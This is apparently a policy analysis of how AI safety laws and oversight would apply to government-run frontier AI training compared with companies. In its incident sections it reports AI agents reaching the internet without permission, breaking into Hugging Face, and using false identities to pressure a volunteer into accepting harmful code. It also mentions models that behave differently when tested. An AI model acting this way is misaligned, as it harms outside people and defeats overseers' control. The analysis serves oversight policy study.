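Finally, the Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program needs the trust of people it does not control. It says it recognised from the start that environmental safety would be key to its ships' acceptance at home and abroad. The ships now visit more than 150 ports in over 50 countries and dependencies. The programme has published environmental reports since the 1960s, and its director wrote to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 2017 that its annual reports on radiation exposure and workplace safety are also public. An AI project could publish similar reports, but if it used its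 models only on secret government networks, it would have less need to earn outsiders' trust.

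## Which AI rules apply to a government developer

A government AI project could choose to adopt the Navy's methods, but its legal obligations would depend mostly on how each AI law defines a developer and which activities that law exempts.

Suppose two developers each train a general-purpose model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, three times the usual threshold in American frontier AI laws. One is a company with annual revenue of $2 billion that sells access to its model. The other is Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, which a limited liability company (LLC) owned by the University of Chicago runs for DOE. Argonne's scientists and other federal agencies use its model, but nobody sells it. For the EU's law, the second developer is instead a laboratory belonging to a member state.

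| Rule | Company | Government laboratory | What it requires before or during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Applies | Applies to civilian use, but not to purely military, national security or research use | Notice that the model will pass 10^25 FLOP |
| California's SB 53 | Applies | Unclear for DOE, possible for its contractor | A published safety framework, from large developers |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Applies if anyone develops or uses the model in the state | Not DOE, but possibly its contractor | A framework and a disclosure statement, from large developers |
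| Illinois's act, from 2027 | Applies | Not DOE, but possibly its contractor | A disclosure statement, then a framework and yearly audits from 2028, from large developers |
| June 2026 testing order | Voluntary | Not designed for it | Optional consultation |
| White House accord | Voluntary, for six companies | Does not apply | Monitoring, by promise |
| White House rules for agencies' AI | Do not apply | Apply to high-impact uses outside national security systems | Nothing specific to training |
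| Risk Evaluation Act (not passed) | Would apply | Probably not DOE, but possibly its contractor | Joining a DOE evaluation programme and handing over data on request |

The entries for the three states describe only the wording of their laws. Even where that wording covers DOE, federal immunity from state law would probably protect it, and might protect its contractor too. None of these rules lets an official refuse permission for a training run.

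### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's definition of an AI developer includes governments. Article 3 defines a "provider" as a person, "public authority, agency or other body" that develops an AI system or a general-purpose model and places it on the market, or puts the system into service. A system is a working product, such as a chatbot, and the model is the trained network inside it.

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training uses more than 10^25 FLOP, and the example model uses 30 times that amount. The provider of such a model must evaluate it, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The provider must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that the model will reach it. Developers plan their computing in advance, so this duty can arise before training ends.

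A government laboratory might avoid these duties by never placing its model on the market, which the Act defines as supplying it "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anyone pays. But under the Act's recitals, which guide courts but do not bind them, a model counts as being on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. A ministry that used its own model to process benefit claims would therefore find it hard to argue that it was not a provider.

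Article 2 excludes AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whoever develops or uses them. The exclusion therefore covers a company's system that serves only the army, but not a ministry's civilian system. It mentions systems but not general-purpose models, so it is less clear how the rules apply if a defence ministry trains a model and a civilian agency later builds on it.

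An excluded system comes into scope when someone uses it for another purpose, even temporarily. The recitals give humanitarian work and law enforcement as examples, and make whoever uses the system this way responsible for its compliance. Training may have ended years before then, and a police force that borrows a system may know little about how the military built it. A system intended for both military and civilian purposes is in scope from the start.

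The research exclusion matters more to a national laboratory. It covers systems and models developed and put into service for the "sole purpose of scientific research and development", so a laboratory would lose it by using the model to make administrative decisions. The Act also excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, which is hard to reconcile with the duty to give notice during training. Whether the rules apply depends largely on how the developer describes its purpose, as with the waste tanks at Hanford.

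Article 99 of the EU AI Act lets each member state decide to what extent its public bodies can be fined, so a ministry in one country could be fined for a violation that carries no fine in another. The European Data Protection Supervisor can fine EU institutions up to €1.5 million for prohibited practices and up to €750,000 for other violations.

General-purpose models have separate rules. The Commission can fine their providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the article on these fines makes no special provision for public bodies. A company with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €60 million, while a government laboratory with no turnover could be fined at most €15 million, which its government would ultimately pay. The Commission's power to restrict or withdraw a model may be a stronger threat, but only to a laboratory that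 has put a model on the market.

### How the states define a developer

California's law has been in force since January 2026. New York's governor signed the amended RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), and the act takes effect in January 2027. Illinois's act takes effect the same month, but many of its duties begin in 2028, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

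All three laws cover a "frontier developer", a person who trains or starts training a model with more than 10^26 operations. A frontier developer must publish basic facts about a model when releasing it, must report critical safety incidents, and must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. A "large frontier developer", which together with its affiliates had gross revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year, must also publish a safety framework and regularly send the state summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models.

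The example company would have all of these duties. It would have to report incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in the other two states, or within 24 hours if someone faces imminent death or serious injury. Catastrophic risk covers single incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, for example if a model helps make a biological weapon or evades its developer's control.

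New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which amended the RAISE Act, defines "person" with a list that runs from individuals to LLCs and ends with "any other nongovernmental organization". The word "other" implies that everything on the list is nongovernmental, which excludes DOE. Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the state Senate passed, has an almost identical definition. California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) does not define "person", but American courts usually presume that the word excludes a sovereign government.

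These definitions may still include the LLC that runs Argonne, because it is a private organisation whose employees would do the training. The LLC could reply that DOE was the real developer because it directed the work and owned the computers. If a court agreed, neither New York's law nor Illinois's would cover the model's developer. A laboratory staffed by federal employees would be outside both laws from the start.

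### Revenue and penalties

The revenue test would leave out a laboratory that the government runs itself, since its money comes from Congress rather than customers. It could cover Argonne, because the laws count the revenue of any organisation that controls the developer. The University of Chicago, which owns the LLC that runs Argonne, takes in far more than $500 million a year. None of the laws defines "gross revenue", so DOE's payments to the LLC might count as well. Whether a laboratory is "large" could therefore depend on a parent organisation's income from tuition and hospital fees, which is unrelated to the danger of the laboratory's models.

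California's legislators wanted the revenue test to spare smaller companies behind the frontier, and revenue is easy to measure. New York originally defined large developers by their computing, a test that a government laboratory could also have met. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the 2026 amendment replaced this with California's revenue test. California may yet move in the other direction, because SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to consider each year, starting by January 2027, whether the definition still covers "well-resourced frontier developers". A test based on resources could include a laboratory with a large supercomputer and no sales.

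The civil penalties in all three laws apply only to large frontier developers. They can reach $1 million per violation in California, and $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones in New York and Illinois. A laboratory that counted as a frontier developer but had too little revenue to be large would still have to report a critical incident, but would not face these penalties if it failed to. California also lets employees who work on safety risks sue a frontier developer of any size that retaliates against them for reporting a serious danger.

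New York and Illinois also prohibit a large frontier developer from developing a model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying a share of the regulator's costs. This requirement comes closest to a condition for starting a training run, but the statement mainly identifies the developer, its owners and its contacts. It does not have to describe the planned model, and neither law expressly lets the state reject a complete statement because the model seems dangerous. The fine for not filing is $1,000 a day.

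Illinois goes further by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, though the developer may restrict copying and note-taking for security reasons. If the law covered Argonne's contractor, an outsider would have regular access to the laboratory's safety work. However, the audit checks compliance with the state's requirements and does not lead to an official decision about whether the model is safe.

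### Federal activity, secrecy and state exemptions

The three state laws exclude risks from "lawful activity of the federal government" from their definitions of catastrophic risk. The example company therefore need not assess the danger of the military lawfully using its model in a war. The exclusion could cover almost everything at Argonne, because training a model for DOE is a lawful federal activity. A narrower reading would exclude only deliberate government actions, so an accident in which the model escaped its operators' control would still count. The laws do not settle which reading is correct. Theft of a model's parameters or loss of control of a model is a reportable incident if it injures someone, whether or not it meets the definition of catastrophic risk.

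A federal laboratory might also have little to publish. The states require a public report when a developer "deploys" a model, which means making it available to a third party for purposes other than development or evaluation. If Argonne's own scientists were the only users, there might be no deployment. A large private company that kept a model to itself would still have to send the state its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. All three laws also let developers withhold information from published documents for national security reasons.

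A state probably could not enforce these rules against a federal laboratory without the clear consent from Congress that *Hancock v. Train* requires. California's law also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. DOE could therefore help exempt a contractor by writing secrecy terms that bar the contractor from reporting to the state. New York's bill has no similar clause.

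New York and California treat their own public AI projects differently. New York exempts academic research at accredited colleges and universities in the state, as well as Empire AI, a computing consortium that the state helps fund. California's SB 53 exempts neither universities nor CalCompute, a public computing cluster that the same law begins planning, preferably within the University of California. A public university might still argue that SB 53 does not cover it because it is not a "person".

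The state laws may also leave a model without a developer when one organisation trains it and another adapts it, as the Pentagon has considered doing with classified data. The laws count later training together with the original run, so the adapted version remains a frontier model. But California and New York define the developer by the computing that "the person has used, or intends to use". A contractor that added a little training might not have used enough to qualify, and the company that built the original did not make the new version. The EU has a similar gap, because under Commission guidelines from 2025, someone who modifies a general-purpose model normally becomes its provider only after using more than a third of the original computing.

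### The June 2026 testing order

The federal government has relied on cooperation with companies. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the executive order of 2 June, begins by rejecting "overly burdensome regulation". The order provides for voluntary tests of models' cyber capabilities. The National Security Agency (NSA) administers the classified benchmarks, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), and its director decides, after consulting other national security officials, which models are "covered frontier models".

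The example company could ask the government during development whether its model qualified, as Morrison Foerster explains. It could then give agencies access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", and work with them on cybersecurity testing and secure deployment, according to Holland & Knight (2026). It could also decline to take part. *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in August that the NSA's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part, so outsiders could not tell how much of the industry the programme reached.

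The order schedules its review around a model's release, and Argonne might never release its model. The President could still instruct DOE to submit a model for testing, more directly than he could instruct a private company. This would give a laboratory's model a check from outside DOE, though the results would probably stay secret and the order gives the NSA no power to block the model.

The NSA would be a less independent judge of a military model, because a model that is good at breaking into computers could be useful to the agency and the rest of the Defense Department. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, has less of a stake in a military or DOE model. Davis Wright Tremaine expects the new process to draw on CAISI's existing evaluations.

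### The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes its four layers of protection. Each company promises to:

- monitor its models during training and deployment, including for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and prevent them from hacking or gaining unintended access to other systems;
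- have an internal team check that these controls work and fix problems;
- hire an independent external auditor to assess the controls;
- have an independent committee of its board oversee the work and receive reports from the internal team and the auditors.

Monitoring during training is a useful commitment, because a model can cause harm before anyone releases it. But the accord is voluntary, so the example company would have no obligations under it if it had not signed. The accord suggests only that turning these steps into law might make sense "over time". Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which contains many of the same principles.

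No government laboratory is a party to the accord, although the government could apply the same steps to its own projects without waiting for Congress. Argonne could easily set up internal controls and a team to check them, but an independent auditor and board committee would be harder to arrange. DOE's oversight office reports to the Secretary of Energy, and the board of Argonne's contractor cannot overrule DOE on what the laboratory should build. An auditor hired by another department would be more independent but would still answer to the same President.

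Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force on 4 October, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). The force coordinates federal AI policy and has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. If that period began with the announcement, the report is due on 1 February 2027. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the force. The vice chairs are the head of the Federal Trade Commission, the head of the federal personnel office, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief.

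Michael's department has considered training models on classified data, so he may have to follow the recommendations he is helping to draft. His experience could be valuable, since he would know what classified projects need. But the force is an advisory group inside the executive branch and cannot order a government developer to do anything.

Under its charter, as reported by Hindustan Times, the force is to consider whether the law should require AI laboratories to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to bypass safeguards. If the resulting proposal covered only companies, a similar incident at Argonne would remain an internal matter for DOE. If it also covered national laboratories, their reports would need to go to someone outside DOE, which runs them. The force is also to consider standards for advanced models, civil liberties and the possible harm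 of excessive regulation.

### Rules for agencies' own AI

The White House also sets rules for AI that federal agencies use. In April 2025 its budget office issued memorandum M-25-21, which requires safeguards for "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety, such as whether someone receives a public benefit. An agency must test such AI and assess its likely impact before using it, then monitor the results and provide appropriate human oversight.

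These rules apply directly to DOE, while the state laws probably do not. They are binding within the executive branch, although an agency's chief AI officer can waive particular safeguards in writing. But the safeguards they require depend on how an agency uses AI, not on how powerful the model is. If Argonne used its model only to suggest new materials for batteries, the high-impact safeguards might never apply, even if the model could also help someone make a weapon. The company would have no direct duties under the memorandum, though an agency that bought its model might ask it for test results.

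M-25-21 also excludes AI that is part of a national security system. The Biden administration issued a separate framework for those systems in October 2024. Like M-25-21, it focused on how agencies used AI, prohibiting some uses and requiring extra care with others. Neither document sets a FLOP threshold or requires an outside body to approve a training run. An agency could therefore finish training a frontier model before it had to decide whether any planned use was high-impact.

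### The Energy Department as evaluator

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would give DOE a much larger role in overseeing frontier AI. The bill, U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), would require the Secretary of Energy to set up an evaluation programme within 90 days of enactment. Legisletter's *S. 2938* records no action since the bill was referred to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced.

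The bill applies to systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. The example company would have to join the programme and, at DOE's request, hand over information such as its code, training data and the model's parameters. These duties would apply to anyone taking steps to start a training run, so they could arise well before release. A developer that failed to take part would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day, and one that had not complied could not release its system.

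DOE would run classified tests for dangers such as a system deceiving its operators, escaping their control or helping a foreign adversary make weapons. It would also arrange independent assessments "to the extent feasible" and give each developer a formal report. But the bill sets no pass mark, so a company that took part and supplied everything DOE requested could still release a system that performed badly. Within 360 days, DOE would recommend a permanent oversight system to Congress, which might include licences. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

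One practical reason to choose DOE is that its laboratories have powerful computers, staff with security clearances and nuclear weapons experts, which a new agency would take years to assemble. The government would also learn more about private training runs from mandatory participation than it does from the voluntary June order.

The bill is much less clear about DOE's own models. A covered developer is a "person" who builds a system "for use in interstate or foreign commerce". The bill does not define "person", and the general definition in federal law lists individuals and private organisations but not government agencies. In 2019 the Supreme Court applied the presumption that the word excludes the federal government, and held that the Postal Service could not use certain patent procedures. DOE would therefore probably not be a covered developer. Argonne's contractor might be, but it could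 argue that a model built for federal scientists was not for use in commerce.

If the bill did cover Argonne, DOE would evaluate a model that its own laboratory had trained with DOE money. A daily fine on DOE would achieve little. Independent assessors could help, but DOE would decide when it was feasible to use them. The arrangement would resemble the AEC's, except that DOE would also examine companies' models while building its own under the Genesis Mission.

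That overlap could also affect the companies. DOE could demand a developer's training data and model parameters, which would be valuable to its own AI projects, and the bill does not require a barrier between the evaluators and the people running those projects. Under the bill, DOE would also propose ways to prevent or manage artificial superintelligence, defined partly as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across most tasks. The options may include nationalisation. A finding that private development was too dangerous could therefore strengthen the case for a government takeover, and DOE would be an obvious candidate to run the nationalised projects.

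Congress could reduce these conflicts by giving another agency responsibility for DOE's models and barring DOE's developers from using what its evaluators collect. Under the bill as written, DOE would recommend whether a new agency should oversee advanced AI, even though that agency might take over DOE's evaluation programme.

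## Whether government-run training would be scrutinised less

The law subjects AI developers to scrutiny, but victims, staff, journalists and outside investigators can also expose their failures. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing AI agents, which are models that carry out a task over many steps with little human direction. The agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's response gives a baseline for judging how a government laboratory might handle a similar failure.

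### The Hugging Face incident in a government laboratory

Suppose two DOE laboratories had run OpenAI's tests, Argonne on an unclassified network and a weapons laboratory on a classified one. OpenAI's handling of the incident is known, though much of the evidence comes from the company. How either laboratory would have behaved can only be inferred, but the legal powers and duties that would apply to them already exist.

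OpenAI had warnings weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team noticed in late May that agents were exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July after an outage, but the leaders handling it did not know about the agents' message board or its significance. They dealt with the faults they could see, and testing resumed. The attack followed within days, and OpenAI's monitoring did not raise the alarm until 19 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed or failed to act on several warnings.

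Argonne would probably do no better, because warnings can get lost between teams in any large organisation. The weapons laboratory might prevent such an attack, since classified networks are separate from the public internet. But the separation would also remove the outsider most likely to notice a failure. In this case that outsider was Hugging Face, and OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in its first statement that Hugging Face had detected and stopped the attack before the two companies spoke. If agents broke into other parts of a classified network, only people with security clearances could discover the break-in.

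OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on 20 July and told Hugging Face. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI found out when it asked for some login credentials to be cancelled and learned that they no longer worked. Argonne would have little reason to delay a similar warning, but officials at the weapons laboratory would first have to decide how much they could tell the victim without revealing the project.

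The agents had also found previously unknown software flaws, and OpenAI reported one of them to the software's maker within days. A government laboratory might not report such a flaw, because a policy the White House published in 2017 lets federal agencies keep one secret after weighing the benefits of reporting it against its value for intelligence or military work.

Hugging Face told the public first, on 16 July, before anyone knew whose agents were responsible. OpenAI followed on 21 July, two days after its own alert. It added details on 28 July, including that the agents had used accounts on four other services, and published a full technical report on 26 August.

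The Federal Information Security Modernization Act gives agencies seven days to notify Congress of a major cyber incident, including one on a system a contractor runs for them. It does not require them to tell the public. Argonne would probably have to comment publicly anyway, because Hugging Face would be free to disclose the attack. If the weapons laboratory were responsible, Congress might receive a classified notice. Hugging Face could still announce that an AI agent had attacked it, but might never learn whose agent it was.

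OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to check its account of the intrusion. It also asked METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI risks, to examine how the agents had behaved. Their analysis ran to 91 pages, more than twice the length of OpenAI's own report. But OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excluded the warnings of May and June and the week in which the agents turned back to OpenAI's own network.

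An investigation at Argonne could be stronger in this respect. Each large federal department has an inspector general, who investigates waste and misconduct and reports to both Congress and the head of the department. DOE's inspector general can choose what to investigate and demand documents, so Argonne could not have limited the inquiry to one week. The inspector general's staff might know little about AI agents, though, and would need outside help. At the weapons laboratory, METR and Redwood could take part only if the government gave their staff security clearances, and the public might see only a summary.

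Official investigations would also differ. Congress, the Federal Trade Commission or a state attorney general can investigate a company without its consent, and none of them is responsible for its products. The FTC's authority covers "persons, partnerships, or corporations", not federal agencies, and a state would face federal immunity. That leaves Congress, GAO and the inspector general to investigate either laboratory. They can examine classified work but generally have to keep what they learn secret.

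After the incident, OpenAI stopped the tests, locked away the model mainly responsible and delayed its frontier runs of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks. The Secretary of Energy could order a pause at either laboratory, and the President could order one across the government, whereas no company executive can pause the whole industry. But both would have to answer for the delay to the project. If the weapons laboratory paused, few outsiders would know that it had, or why it resumed.

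### The UK AI Security Institute's own incident

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is the British government body that tests frontier models. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, a few days after OpenAI's disclosure, agents in one of its cybersecurity tests took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the live internet.

AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 such actions in 10 of 122 test runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious episode, an agent used false identities to press a volunteer to accept harmful code into a public software project. The episode lasted 34.5 hours, according to The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests*. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. Unlike OpenAI, AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access. It had also turned off some of the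 models' safety filters to find out what the models could do at their most capable.

UK AISI's own security staff discovered the problem on the morning of 28 July, when they noticed unusual data leaving a test system. They stopped the tests within an hour. Their general network monitoring caught the activity three days after it began, because nobody had set up live monitoring of the tests. The institute admitted that it had not reconsidered the risk of internet access quickly enough as models improved.

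Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) reported that UK AISI published its account on 4 August. UK AISI took a week to publish after detecting the problem, while OpenAI took two days. But OpenAI's agents had been active for longer before anyone caught them, so both organisations told the public roughly ten days after their agents began attacking outsiders. UK AISI warned GitHub, the code-sharing platform where much of the activity took place, before publishing.

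AISI's outside review was less complete than OpenAI's. In August it planned an independent review by METR but had not settled the scope. It then paused its riskiest cyber tests, and resumed most of its work around 1 October after improving its security with support from the National Cyber Security Centre (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). AISI (2026) published its own investigation of the models' behaviour on 23 October, and Anthropic conducted a separate one. Neither the centre nor Anthropic was disinterested, because the centre is part of the same government as AISI and Anthropic made the model that took most of the actions.

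Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* quotes the centre's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, as saying that detecting incidents after the fact "will not be enough". His criticism was mild and general, but an official in a secret programme could not have made it in public.

UK AISI's openness is good evidence that a government body can promptly admit an embarrassing failure, but weaker evidence that a government would do so when it had trained the model itself. The models in this incident belonged to other organisations, and because the institute exists to find dangerous behaviour, publishing helped to show the value of its work. The incident would also have been hard to hide, because members of the public had seen the agent's activity and challenged it. A laboratory whose own model misbehaved on a private network would have less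 to gain from publishing and would find the incident easier to conceal.

### The conflict of interest and the profit motive

The argument that government-run training would receive less scrutiny starts from the conflict of interest that led to the AEC's breakup. Companies have this conflict too, but the government can oversee them with less at stake. When the government is the developer, one part of it has to oversee another.

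One reply is that a government has no profit motive, so a public laboratory has no share price to protect and no need to release a product before a competitor does. It may also be more believable when it reports a danger. The Decoder notes that critics accused OpenAI and Anthropic of exaggerating the risks of rogue agents, and that this accusation is harder to make against UK AISI.

But officials have other reasons to hurry. The AEC had no shareholders when it withheld the warning about the Fermi 1 reactor, and the experts who reviewed DOE's pilot reactors had a presidential deadline to meet. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) expects that, without strong safeguards, the incentives in a government project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human abilities in all cognitive areas, would favour staff who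 are less worried about safety. A project that doesn't seek profit has one less source of pressure, but how much that helps depends on what its leaders have promised and to whom.

### Secrecy, security and expertise

A government project would probably keep more secrets than a company would, so fewer people could check its work. Secrecy was enough to end a lawsuit that workers at Groom Lake brought against the Air Force.

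Secrecy also has a safety benefit, because a thief who copies a model's parameters can run it without the developer's safeguards. Hastings-Woodhouse cites research by the RAND Corporation, a policy institute, which found that companies may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing a model unless the government helps them. Belfield (2024) wrote in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that no company then met even the third of RAND's five security levels, at which a developer could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. A government laboratory that already guards nuclear secrets would start with better security than these companies.

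Government scientists also have classified knowledge that private evaluators lack. A nuclear weapons designer can judge whether a model's answer would help someone build a bomb, while an outside tester may not know which details matter. This is a strong argument for government testing of weapons risks, but a weaker one for government testing of whether a model could evade its operators' control, because much of the expertise on that is in companies and nonprofits. OpenAI turned to METR and Redwood for this reason, and a classified project might find it hard to bring them in.

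An agency can keep a model's parameters secret and still publish that an incident took place, when it happened and who investigated it. But the officials who run the training usually also decide what to classify, and they can easily use the reasons for hiding technical details to hide their mistakes.

### Penalties and their substitutes

Government developers would face fewer fines than companies, because AI laws often don't cover them and immunity protects them from many penalties. The studies of power plants and water utilities offer some evidence that public bodies break certain rules more often than private ones, though the pattern is not consistent.

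However, the fines that companies face for breaking AI safety laws are small. California's maximum penalty of $1 million is 0.05 per cent of annual revenue for a developer that takes in $2 billion a year. Exempting a government laboratory from such fines would make little difference by itself. Lawsuits, lost customers and worried investors can cost a company far more, and a government laboratory is largely free of these pressures.

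Political consequences could take the place of fines. Congress can cut a project's budget, and the President can dismiss its director. Either would hurt more than a $1 million fine, but politicians do not reliably punish unsafe decisions. A six-month delay to a model is a public failure, but a director who skips a test without causing an accident may look successful, particularly if few people know the test existed.

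### Who could challenge the project

Private developers have many potential challengers, including customers, competitors, insurers, journalists and former employees. A government project would have fewer, and its staff could be prosecuted for discussing classified problems with a reporter.

Contractors' employees have some protection when they report "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety" through approved channels. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that such a danger could be hard to prove for AI, because experts disagree about how likely the dangers are and when they would arise. An engineer who thinks a model has a 5 per cent chance of escaping control might have a serious concern but no specific danger to report. Hastings-Woodhouse would also let employees raise objections anonymously through a representative, since fear of retaliation has discouraged people from using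 existing channels for dissent.

The government has official watchdogs that companies lack. Congressional committees can question officials and withhold funding, GAO can audit DOE's programmes, and the inspector general can investigate without being asked by the Secretary. Anyone can request DOE's records under the Freedom of Information Act and sue if it refuses, but the Act doesn't cover private companies such as OpenAI.

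These watchdogs have weaknesses. President Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general in January 2025, including DOE's. A federal judge later found that he had broken the law by not giving Congress proper notice, but did not reinstate the inspectors. For the most secret defence programmes, a department can limit its reports to the chair and senior minority member of each defence committee. A handful of legislators, with few technical staff cleared to help them, would then have to judge an AI project mainly on what its managers told them. The Freedom of Information Act does not require agencies to release properly classified records.

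Outside oversight of private developers is also weak, which may be the best reply to the argument that government-run training would be scrutinised less. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) notes that UK AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model and relies on goodwill. In September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving the institute access, the first time it had left the institute out of pre-release testing. The institute's director had to explain the decision in a letter to a parliamentary committee. Later in September the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until US officials had reviewed them (ITPro, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

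By October the institute was testing the latest models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. In The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said a country relying on others' technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

The dispute shows that scrutiny of companies can be fragile, so a government project would not be replacing a strong system. But it also suggests that a government project could be more closed. If the White House did ask companies to withhold their models from a close ally's testers, it could also withhold a model it owned, and no company would be able to refuse.

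Whether government-run training would be scrutinised less therefore depends heavily on how secret it is. An open DOE laboratory that answered records requests and worked with its inspector general might receive more scrutiny than a private company does now, whereas a classified one would probably receive less, because its overseers would work in private and it would lack the kind of people who exposed OpenAI's failure.

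### Pressure from rivalry

A government project might also take more risks because of competition with another country. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI. The leaders of a project that begins as a race have a reason to treat any delay as dangerous. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that when safety tests are inconclusive, fear of an adversary may lead the project to accept some risk of catastrophe.

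But companies race too, and she cites a version of Anthropic's safety policy that allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a less cautious competitor got ahead. If one government project replaced the competing companies, she argues, it could set a single threshold for pausing development, and no domestic rival would be left to carry on. A government can also negotiate with foreign rivals and use its intelligence agencies to find out how far ahead they really are.

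This is a real advantage, but it applies only to domestic competition. The project would still have foreign rivals, and governments do not always slow down when they learn that a rival is behind. In late 1944, Allied investigators found strong evidence that Germany was far from building an atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project continued, and only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, is known to have left for that reason. By then the project had other goals, a large workforce and factories close to completion. An AI project could build similar momentum.

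### How far the nuclear analogy holds

AI models differ from reactors in ways that affect how well the AEC's history applies to them. A reactor stays in one place, where a regulator can inspect it and shut it down. Anyone with a model's parameters can copy them, and a regulator that orders one copy deleted may not know about the others. This strengthens the case for checking a model before or during training, because a mistake may be impossible to reverse. The ease of copying also makes outside access riskier, since each additional person or computer with access to the parameters gives a thief another opportunity. But evaluators can often test a model on the developer's own machines without taking a copy.

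AI models may also be hazardous at an earlier stage than reactors, while their developers are still training or testing them. A reactor without fuel cannot melt down, and the NRC can examine one thoroughly before it produces any power. OpenAI never planned to release the model mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face, and the versions UK AISI tested were not on sale either. A rule that applies only at release would have come too late in both cases. This strengthens the argument for outside oversight of government laboratories in particular, since they may never release their models.

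People living near a reactor or a leaking waste tank know they are at risk. They can organise, vote and sue, and at Hanford the state government became an important check on DOE. An AI agent can harm people anywhere, and its victims may have no connection to one another or to the laboratory, so no town or state would have the same reason to watch an AI project closely. The government would have to create some of the outside pressure that nuclear sites attracted naturally, which is another reason for a formal overseer.

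The lack of accepted standards is a reason to think the opposite. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that reactor designers must show the NRC that they expect a serious core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years. Engineers can estimate this figure by studying how often pumps, valves and operators fail. Nobody can yet make a comparable estimate for an AI model escaping control. Tests may also mislead, because some models can recognise a test and behave differently during it. AISI could not establish when its agents understood that they were acting in the real world, even with records of everything they had done.

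A regulator without clear standards might approve dangerous models or block safe ones for poor reasons. That is a good argument against copying the NRC's licences directly, but it does not favour self-regulation, because a developer that judges itself without clear standards has even more freedom to decide that its work is safe. The AEC had that freedom when it let construction of Fermi 1 begin. An overseer can also be useful before standards exist, for example by collecting incident reports and checking whether a laboratory followed its own rules.

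The NRC's pace also weakens the analogy. Even its unusually quick approval of a small reactor in 2026 took more than a year, long enough for several generations of AI models to appear. An AI overseer would need to decide in days or weeks, leaving little time for the public hearings and appeals that allow the NRC's decisions to be challenged. The analogy is therefore stronger as a warning about who should make safety decisions than as a guide to procedure.

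AI training, like nuclear work, relies on large, expensive facilities. Belfield argues that AI may be even easier to monitor, because only one to three companies carry out many of the steps in making advanced chips. By comparison, between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the export-controlled nuclear-related goods. He also cites a projection that the largest training run in 2030 could need 5 gigawatts of power, about as much as the biggest nuclear plants produce. Outsiders would probably notice a data centre of that size even if its work was secret.

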